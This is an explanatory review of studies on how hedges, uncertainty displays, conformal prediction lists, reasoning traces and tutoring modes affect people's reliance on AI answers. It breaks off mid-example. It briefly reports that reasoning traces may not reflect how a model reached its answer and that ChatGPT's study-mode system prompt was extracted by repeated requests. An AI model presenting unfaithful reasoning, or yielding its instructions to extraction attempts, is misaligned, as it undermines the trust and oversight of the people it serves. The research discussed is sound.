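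*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in AI answers by giving 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right on half the questions. In one of these groups, half the answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but", and the third saw no hedges.

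People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The result is more surprising than it first appears because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so that they could compare hedged and unhedged versions of both right and wrong answers. A hedge therefore carried no information about whether an answer was right, and the gain probably came from hedges prompting people to check further. The AI was also wrong half the time, so doubting it often helped. Overruling a more accurate AI helps much less often, so random hedges on one that is right 90% of the time might well make people's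 judgments worse.

### Highlighted words and flagged claims

When a long answer mixes sound and doubtful claims, a single percentage or hedge cannot show which are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail against no display, using 192 people and a similar set of eight hard medical questions. Everyone read the same answers, which GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

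One group saw a bar with an uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw the answer as a map, with a central claim connected to arguments for and against it, and an uncertainty score on each. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. The word scores came from the probability the model gave each word while generating the answer, so a word with a probability of 90% had an uncertainty of 10%. The scores in the other two displays came from asking the model to rate its own uncertainty.

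| | No display | Whole answer | Argument map | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading words by their probability made people agree with the AI significantly more often. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so overreliance rose, underreliance fell, and accuracy did not change. One possible reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable it was, which is only loosely related to whether the sentence is true. A model may split probability between two synonyms but assign a high probability to a false date. Readers could also assume that unshaded passages had been checked. Some participants did find the shading useful for deciding where to look.

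People checked outside sources less when they had the argument map. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without a display. They also reported relying on the AI more and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and her colleagues suggest that the map was clear enough for people to judge reliability without leaving the page. A less favourable reading is that people replaced outside evidence with more text from the model they were supposed to be checking.

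Some evidence supports the favourable reading. People with the map checked outside sources more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people without a display showed no significant difference. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers are inconsistent with its overall average for link clicks. The better-aimed checking did not lead to more accurate answers.

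The three displays differed in their level of detail, their method of estimating uncertainty, and their visual form. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this because the methods differ in real products too, but it means the word-level result could be due to shading, word probabilities, or the level of detail. They also deliberately kept answers where the model was overconfident and wrong, since current models behave this way, and no display could have warned people about those. Sources and visible inconsistencies in an answer can also prompt doubt, and they don't depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

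### A set of candidate answers

Instead of giving one answer with a confidence score, an AI can list every answer that remains plausible. A short list signals confidence and a long one signals doubt. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists with a guarantee about how often they contain the right answer. The most common version works as follows:

1. Set aside a number of cases, *n*, that the model did not see in training and that already have a confirmed answer.
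2. Give each case a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly on that case.
3. Choose a tolerable rate of misses, *α*. Put the scores in order from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score each possible answer in the same way, and list all those at or below the threshold.

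Suppose a model classifies photographs of rashes as eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. On nine held-out photographs, the probabilities it gave the correct diagnosis were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If the clinic tolerates misses in 20% of cases, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The list for each new patient will include any diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

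| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Eczema |
| Patient B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Eczema, psoriasis |
| Patient C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

Over many patients, the list will contain the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time, because a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. With nine earlier cases, the new case has ten possible positions and at least an eight in ten chance of landing in one of the first eight. If the patients change, for instance when the clinic starts seeing children, the guarantee no longer holds.

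The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated. A poor model gets higher scores on the held-out cases, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer. The lists can become too long to help a doctor, for example if they include every possible diagnosis.

The guarantee is also easy to misread because it applies to the lists as a whole, not to patient A's list in particular. A list with all three diagnoses always contains the right one, so shorter lists can contain it less than 80% of the time while the average stays above 80%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that even researchers misinterpret 95% confidence intervals, which rest on the same kind of long-run frequency. It also argues that the method leaves open how a person should best use a list. A doctor might treat it as a shortlist, or order more tests when it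 is long. Lists like these are optimal for people who want to do as well as possible in the worst case, but many decisions don't call for that much caution.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires the expert to choose from the AI's list of possible answers, so the expert never has to work out when to trust the AI. Accuracy is then the share of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by how often the expert picks it when it is there. If 95% of lists contain the right answer but are so long that the expert picks it only 70% of the time, accuracy is about 67%. Shorter lists that contain it 85% of the time, from which the expert picks correctly 85% of the time, would give about 72%. A designer can adjust the threshold for including answers to find the highest accuracy. If every list has a single entry, the AI decides alone,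 and if every list has all the answers, the expert gets no help.

In simulations with synthetic and real expert predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found that requiring experts to choose from a system's list of answers can make them more accurate, and that the system tolerates differences in the underlying model's accuracy. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) points out that the method for finding the best threshold assumes a simplified model of expert behavior, and that the evaluation uses the same model. Experts also cannot give the right answer when it is missing from the list, even if they know it. Accuracy doesn't measure this restriction, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of leaving decisions to the person.

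Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomized trial in which people saw lists of a model's candidate answers. Some participants saw conformal lists, which vary in length, and others saw fixed-length lists with the same coverage guarantee. Participants with the conformal lists were significantly more accurate. Only the conformal lists showed through their length how uncertain the model was, so the result suggests that the uncertainty signal itself helped. However, outperforming people with fixed-length lists is an easier test than outperforming the AI alone.

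A list of possible answers may help where a percentage does not because it gives doubtful users alternatives to consider. A low confidence score leaves people to come up with their own alternative, which Zhang's and Steyvers's participants could rarely do well. Choosing between eczema and psoriasis, for example, requires less knowledge than diagnosing a rash from scratch.

### Where the signal comes from

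All these displays depend on an uncertainty estimate from the model or from a calculation on its outputs. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the model's own estimate in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, to train Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to state a confidence score after each answer. A right answer with stated confidence *p* received a reward of 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one received −*p*².

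This formula makes accurate confidence the most profitable policy. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

which is highest when *p* = *q*. For an answer with a 36% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 36% earns 0.13 on average, while a stated confidence of 90% loses 0.16.

On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take more than one step to answer, training had the following effect.

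| HotpotQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.7% | 35.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.459 | 0.085 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 50% | 92.2% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 85% | 29% |

The model did not answer more questions correctly, but its confidence became far more informative. A better uncertainty signal therefore doesn't require a more accurate model. The improvement did require training the model, so a company that controls only the layout of its product could not have achieved it.

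Results varied between question sets. On TriviaQA, calibration error fell only from 0.242 to 0.211, while accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The trained model's average confidence works out at about 48%, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident. A user who took those scores at face value would have rejected many correct answers.

Guo and his colleagues also compared training with simpler methods, averaging results over five question sets. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true barely reduced calibration error, from 0.357 to 0.340. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidence scores with a single formula, cut the error to 0.185 in its simplest form, but 69% of wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. Because the formula keeps the scores in the same order, it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Training cut the error to 0.036 and the share of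 wrong answers with confidence above 50% to 3%.

Companies that cannot train the model can still correct the hedges in its answers after it has written them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system that estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts the estimate using a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and looks up hedging phrases that convey the adjusted level. A second model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Across five families of models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to set it up. Language models judged how confident each phrase sounds in place of human readers, so the results do not show how people would respond. Like temperature scaling, the adjustment cannot identify a wrong answer that the original estimate ranked above the right ones.

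People did not use the scores in Guo's study either. When the model's confidence was low, software looked up documents and had the model answer again. This system looked up documents for about half the questions and answered 41.6% of all questions correctly. The untrained model answered 25.9% correctly without documents and 28.4% when documents were looked up every time. Some of the gain may come from the training, but most of it probably comes from being able to look things up when confidence is low. A person with a good search tool and time to use it might benefit in the same way, although the participants in the word-shading experiment had a search tool and did no better.

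## Showing the AI's reasoning

Showing the AI's reasoning gives users something to check for themselves, whereas with an uncertainty display they have to take the estimate on trust. This difference should matter most when the model is confident and wrong.

### What an assistant can show

"Showing the reasoning" can mean at least five different things, and a result about one of them may not hold for another.

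| Form | What the user sees | Where users meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The text the model produced before its answer | Some open models, such as DeepSeek R1 |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter account of the trace | Assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Explanation after the answer | An argument that the answer is right | Most chatbots, often without asking |
| Cited sources | Links or passages from documents | AI search tools and research assistants |
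| Two-sided explanation | Arguments for and against the answer | Any chatbot, if the user asks for one |

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that the three large companies in the table do not show users the raw trace, only what seems to be a summary of it. Raw traces are hard to read. In one example from the paper, the trace for a single integral runs to several hundred words, goes back several times to check a step, and ends with notes on how to format the answer.

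Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately records how the model reached its answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. A language model chooses each word through calculations inside its network, and the trace contains only the words that came out. Training that rewards right answers does not require those words to describe the calculations. The trace influences the answer, because the model takes in what it has already written before producing the next word. Still, a model could recognise a well-known exam problem, settle on the answer at once, and write out a derivation anyway. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models reached correct answers after traces that meant nothing to a reader, and others that found correct traces only loosely related to correct answers. An explanation written afterwards is even less of a record, since a different model can write it.

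Whether the reasoning an AI shows is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the answer than to engineers who want to debug the model or predict how it will behave on new cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions about accepting an answer. If every step of a proof is valid, for example, the conclusion is true whether or not the model got there that way.

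### Three premises

Showing an AI's reasoning helps users catch wrong answers only if they read it, it reveals errors they can see, and they then reject or correct the answer. If users read the reasoning for 70% of wrong answers, spot the error in 70% of those, and act on 70% of the errors they spot, they will reject or correct only about 34% of the wrong answers. The reasoning behind right answers must also look sound, or users will reject those too.

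### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or do the task alone, and chooses by weighing the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. For example, people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

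A simplified version shows what an explanation can change. Suppose a right answer is worth *v* to someone, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and checking takes effort worth *e* but leaves the person right in a larger share *g*. Accepting everything earns *av* on average, and checking earns *gv* − *e*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

*e* < (*g* − *a*)*v*

If a right answer is worth $1, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking would raise that to 95%, a person should check only if they value the effort at less than 15 cents. An explanation helps by reducing the effort of checking, so it saves nothing if following it takes as much work as doing the task. By the same reasoning, people have less reason to check as models become more accurate, because checking improves accuracy by less.

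Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in which a simulated AI told participants which exit a maze led to. Some participants also saw an explanation. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes four kinds of explanation that differ in how much work they leave to the user.

| Explanation | How the user checks it |
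|---|---|
| Written turn-by-turn directions | Follow every turn through the maze |
| The AI's path in red | Follow the line and look for a wall it crosses |
| A red path that stops at any wall | See whether the line reaches the exit |
| A path that is red up to a wall and blue beyond it | Look for a change of colour |

Written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. On easy mazes, none of the explanations helped, presumably because people could solve the maze themselves just as quickly. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on harder mazes, and reduced it more when the highlight was easier to read. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more on harder mazes, and valued simple explanations more than complex ones.

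Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many earlier disappointments. In a reading comprehension task, for instance, reading the AI's explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage. They say the same of food tasks like the one Buçinca and colleagues used, since a person who can check the AI's estimates for each ingredient could estimate the meal about as easily. Cognitive forcing functions also fit this account, because they change the effort each option takes.

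Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, though, because a wrong path has to cross a wall, so the explanation shows the mistake. The two simplest explanations also depended on software that could detect the wall, and that software could have withheld the path instead. The plain red line is a fairer test of explanations because the user has to find the wall.

### Answers that people can verify

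Fok and Weld make the broader claim that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. One is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can check a proposed one link by link. Such checks may not rule out a solution, however. A path that crosses no walls proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route.

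In most tasks in this research, users can't verify the AI's answer from its explanation. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the facts that counted most in its prediction. The list describes the prediction, but even a careful reading can't tell a judge whether this defendant will reoffend. At best, the judge can see that the AI gave weight to something absurd.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three the pair did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

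The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results had appeared. Their labels also don't depend only on the type of explanation, since a written rationale counts as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic questions or questions about a long document. Each label may be reasonable, because checking one fact is easier than checking a chain of inferences. A stronger test would label new tasks before anyone ran the experiment.

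A later experiment on general-knowledge questions (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations tended to make people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies within an answer also helped people recognise that it was unreliable. Unlike an explanation, which is more text from the same model, a source offers evidence from outside it. But sources work only if they are real and people open them, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that models sometimes invent citations or misrepresent what a document contains.

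### Spotting errors in the reasoning

When users have no source to check, they have to find errors in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one step-by-step argument each, written by a model, about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. They checked the arguments for errors, then planted a mistake in some of them. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

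| Reasoning chain | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of contradictions and invented details, but only about 40% of missing steps. Some of those 40% were probably guessing, since 15.5% of readers also reported an error in a sound chain of reasoning. Missing steps are harder to notice because the reader has to know what should be there. They are also the error users are most likely to face, as Park and colleagues found them more often than any other error in the ordinary output of six models.

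Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust has little to do with how closely they examine the reasoning, but their figures suggest a stronger connection. Readers who reported errors tended to trust the system less, and trust was one point lower for reasoning chains with an invented detail than for sound ones. The cause could run either way, because people who dislike a verdict may look harder for mistakes. Moral questions also have no answer key, so readers could check the verdict only against their own views. Detection rates are probably lower in everyday use, because everyone in this experiment had to answer a question about errors, which works like a mild forcing function.

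Fluent explanations may reassure people even when they are unrelated to the answer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with two language models standing in for human readers. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Explanations taken from a different week raised the models' confidence nearly as much as the correct ones. When the researchers corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts, the models recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The model that wrote the explanations had described the corrupted data as though it made sense.

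People might respond differently, so the study is weak evidence about human users. Its results are more relevant to companies that use one model to check another's work.

### Traces and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of shown reasoning in one experiment, using problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each person eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's eight problems correctly and the other four incorrectly. Participants only had to judge whether each AI answer was correct, and they earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

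The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw GPT-4o mini's summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's argued both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgments that were right |
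|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

The rejection rates for wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns. Half of the answers were right, so the share of right judgments is the average of the rates at which people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. For traces, the rejection rate is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%. The paper also reports acceptance of right and wrong answers directly, and those figures differ from these by about a percentage point.

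In Palod and colleagues' data, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided explanations did. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, a simple measure of this ability, was about 21 points with either, compared with about 8 points for the answer alone. The paper concludes that traces persuade without informing and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these data do not support the word "only".

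The paper notes that people who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw summaries also did both, but by smaller margins. In the figures the paper reports directly, so did people who saw traces, though their acceptance of wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower.

The paper also says that traces increase false trust, which it defines as the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. Its own table shows the opposite, with false trust at 47.3% for the answer alone, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. The paper attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but participants were assigned to groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group.

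How readily people accept answers does seem to differ. Traces made people more likely to accept right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones about the same. Two-sided explanations made people somewhat more cautious, which helped with wrong answers but lost part of the gain on right ones. Even these differences are uncertain. The 8-point difference in rejecting wrong answers is about eight judgments out of roughly a hundred in each group, which chance alone could easily produce, and the results section includes no significance tests.

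The choice between the two also depends on how often the AI is right. Palod and colleagues chose an AI accuracy of 50% so that accepting every answer would not be a good strategy. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would judge about 70% of its answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer. By the same calculation, judging each answer is better than accepting them all only when the AI is right less than about 65% of the time with traces, or 62% with two-sided explanations. But people might accept more answers once they learned that the AI was good.

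Before seeing each answer, participants said how well they knew the problem. When they said they knew the solution immediately, 80% of their judgments were right if they saw only the answer, and 61.5% were right if they also saw a two-sided explanation. This may be because DeepSeek V3 had to write a case against every answer, including the correct ones. In the paper's worked example, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it mostly lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who knows the material doesn't need these doubts but may take them seriously.

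Two-sided explanations helped most when people thought they could solve a problem with more time. In those cases, people who saw these explanations judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for people who saw only the answer. When people said they could not solve the problem, traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%). Each comparison includes only part of an already small group.

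Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the explanations that a different model wrote to argue for the answer, and for 56.5% of the model's own traces. Yet they judged answers more accurately when they found a trace unhelpful. In those cases they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87%, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they found a summary unhelpful, 58% were right. A confused trace may be a sign of a wrong answer, and a summary may remove some of that confusion.

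A two-sided explanation is the same for every reader. Buçinca and another group of colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which explain how the AI's choice differs from the one a person would probably make. People who received them later made better decisions on their own than people who received ordinary one-sided explanations. The other experiments in this section did not measure unassisted performance. A likely reason is that a contrastive explanation addresses the mistake the user was about to make, whereas an argument for the AI's answer leaves users to work out where their own thinking went wrong. Other designers phrase the explanation as a question, which is closer to Socratic modes.

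### When doubt does not change behaviour

Even people who become suspicious may not act on their suspicion. *PaperTrail* describes an interface that breaks an AI's answers into claims and matches each one with evidence in the source documents. It marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the documents that the answer leaves out. Park's readers often overlooked such omissions.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source citations for the other. One draft compared four papers about Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critics.

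| Average result | Source citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and ease of use fell significantly, while the other two measures didn't change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour, and suggest that people kept the AI's text to avoid a tiring task. Participants were volunteers, aimed to finish each task in about 20 minutes, and often waited about 90 seconds for the system to answer questions they asked. If people check less when checking takes more effort, we would expect little extra checking in those conditions.

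The measure of behaviour is also rough, because it counts the words people changed rather than the mistakes they removed. Someone who checks a draft carefully may delete only one false sentence, and so change fewer words than a careless person who rewrites half of it for style. The experiment shows that PaperTrail did not make people edit more, but it doesn't show whether they accepted fewer errors.

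### Questioning answers in ordinary conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to AI answers in real conversations. They used 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, drawn from two collections. One contains chats that people shared publicly from services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. A language model classified each user's reply as accepting the answer, checking it (for instance, by asking for a source) or challenging it (for instance, by offering a correction).

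When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged it. People probably did more checking than this figure captures, since the records don't show whether they opened a link or searched elsewhere. The figure could also overstate how often people question answers, because it leaves out answers that received no reply.

Users often had little to inspect. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. In a small check, the software that detected these appeals was wrong about a third of the time. After adjusting for this, answers with such appeals still outnumber answers with web addresses by about 16 to 1. Some links may also have disappeared when the services exported the conversations. Even so, many users would have seen an answer that sounded well sourced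 but gave them no source to open.

The evidence on reasoning traces was mixed. Compared with other answers, those with a trace drew more challenges relative to checks in the publicly shared chats, but fewer in the ChatGPT collection. The two collections differ in their users, models and the parts of each conversation they preserve, so neither pattern shows how a trace affects readers.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%). An answer's features, including links, hedges and traces, predicted the user's next reply only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.55). The topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation predicted it somewhat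 better (0.59).

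## Answer-withholding and Socratic modes

In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users checked or challenged fewer than a third of the checkable answers they replied to. Answer-withholding modes avoid this problem by not giving a complete answer, at least at first. Most designs described so far are meant to improve the immediate decision, but designers usually withhold answers to build users' later skill, accepting slower work now.

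### Five ways to hold back

| Form | What the AI holds back | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the final answer | The last step or the finished product | Nothing, unless the user leaves the mode |
| Ladder of hints | The answer and the more revealing hints | Asking again, or failing again |
| Questions only | Every statement about the solution | The user works it out |
| Attempt first | All help | The user submits a try |
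| Timed delay | All help | The clock |

A mode that withholds the final answer can still show every step leading up to it. If hints become more explicit with each request, a student who keeps asking soon reaches the answer without thinking. Asking only questions prevents this but can leave people stuck, because questions can't elicit a formula from someone who has never seen it.

Cognitive forcing functions include asking users for their own answer first and making them wait before they see the AI's. Buçinca's meal experiment tested both. Participants saw the AI's answer as soon as they had guessed or the delay had ended, whereas a tutor would respond to the attempt and might still withhold the answer.

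### Socratic and clarifying questions

In a Socratic question, the AI asks the user to work out an answer it could have given. In a clarifying question, it asks for something only the user knows, such as their budget for a hotel. The two look alike on screen, but once the user answers a clarifying question, the AI does the work.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. Each person saw three AI-written plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to be done in one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and their plans reflected the answers.

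People who had answered questions spent less time reading the plans (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of them unchanged, both sound plans (76% against 61%) and flawed ones (52% against 39%). The gap in acceptance between sound and flawed plans was about the same with or without questions, so the questions made people more accepting without clearly making them worse at telling the plans apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people who answered no questions got plans that ignored their preferences, which gave them more reason to request changes.

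More worryingly, people in the questioned group pointed out the mistake 23% of the time when it was in a part of the plan the AI had asked about, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the AI had dealt with whatever it asked about.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish questions that clarify a request from questions that prompt the user to reason, but one product can ask both kinds. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) describes instructions for Google's model to ask about ambiguous requests and to guide students towards homework answers.

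### How study mode and its rivals work

OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) and *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) both describe it as running on custom system instructions, rather than a separate model, that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and education specialists. The company chose this method because it could revise instructions quickly, although this made some behaviour inconsistent, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

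On launch day, the GitHub user brumar (2025) posted what appears to be the full text of study mode's instructions in *openAI study mode (unconfirmed)*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought it genuine because he tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal its instructions and received the same text each time. Under these roughly one-page instructions, the model must find out the user's level, build on what they know, and never do their work for them. If the user brings a maths problem, the model must not solve it in its first reply. Instead, it must go through the problem one step at a time, asking a single question at each step and waiting for a response. In quizzes, the user gets two tries before the model reveals the answer. Study mode therefore mixes several of the forms in the table above.

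Instructions like these make a direct answer less likely but do not block it. OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says that the mode sometimes gives one, and suggests asking for hints instead. The mode now works with every ChatGPT model, and users can switch it off at any point in a conversation. Schools on some education plans can require it, and parents can schedule hours when a teenager's new chats start in it. Neither control covers Projects (saved workspaces) or GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT).

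ChatGPT's study mode can behave very differently from ordinary ChatGPT. Testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, asked ChatGPT about *To Kill a Mockingbird*, then told it to shorten its answer and add typos to sound like a ninth grader. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), the ordinary version complied, while study mode declined and offered to help the student shape their own paragraph.

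Anthropic introduced a learning mode for its assistant, Claude, almost four months before study mode. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives sample questions, such as how students would approach a problem or what evidence supports their conclusion. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a calculus course. They tell Claude to ask leading questions and not to solve homework problems, but to produce flashcards, summaries and study guides directly when a student asks. That exception is debatable, since writing a summary can be a good way to learn the material.

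Claude's learning mode was at first only for universities. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported its release to everyone in August 2025, as a "Learning" option in Claude's menu of response styles. A later Anthropic help page lists four preset styles, but not Learning, so users may now have to look for it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a Learning style for its coding tool, Claude Code. Claude writes the routine code but leaves a few lines for the user wherever there is a real design decision, such as how to handle errors, so the user's effort goes to the parts where judgment matters. According to Anthropic, this style is also a change to the system prompt.

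Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini app in August 2025. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, writes that better prompting was not enough to make a useful learning tool. Google therefore gave a family of models called LearnLM further training in teaching, then built those abilities into Gemini. Guided Learning also relies on detailed system instructions, so it differs from study mode only in degree. By June 2026, Kirtikar and Walport (2026), in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*, had announced study notebooks, which start with a diagnostic quiz and update the lessons as the student's results change.

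### One problem, two assistants

Suppose a student asks for help with this problem. A coat costs $60 after a 25% discount, so what did it cost before?

An ordinary assistant explains that $60 is 75% of the old price, divides 60 by 0.75, and gives the answer, $80. The student may study the explanation like a worked example in a textbook or copy the answer.

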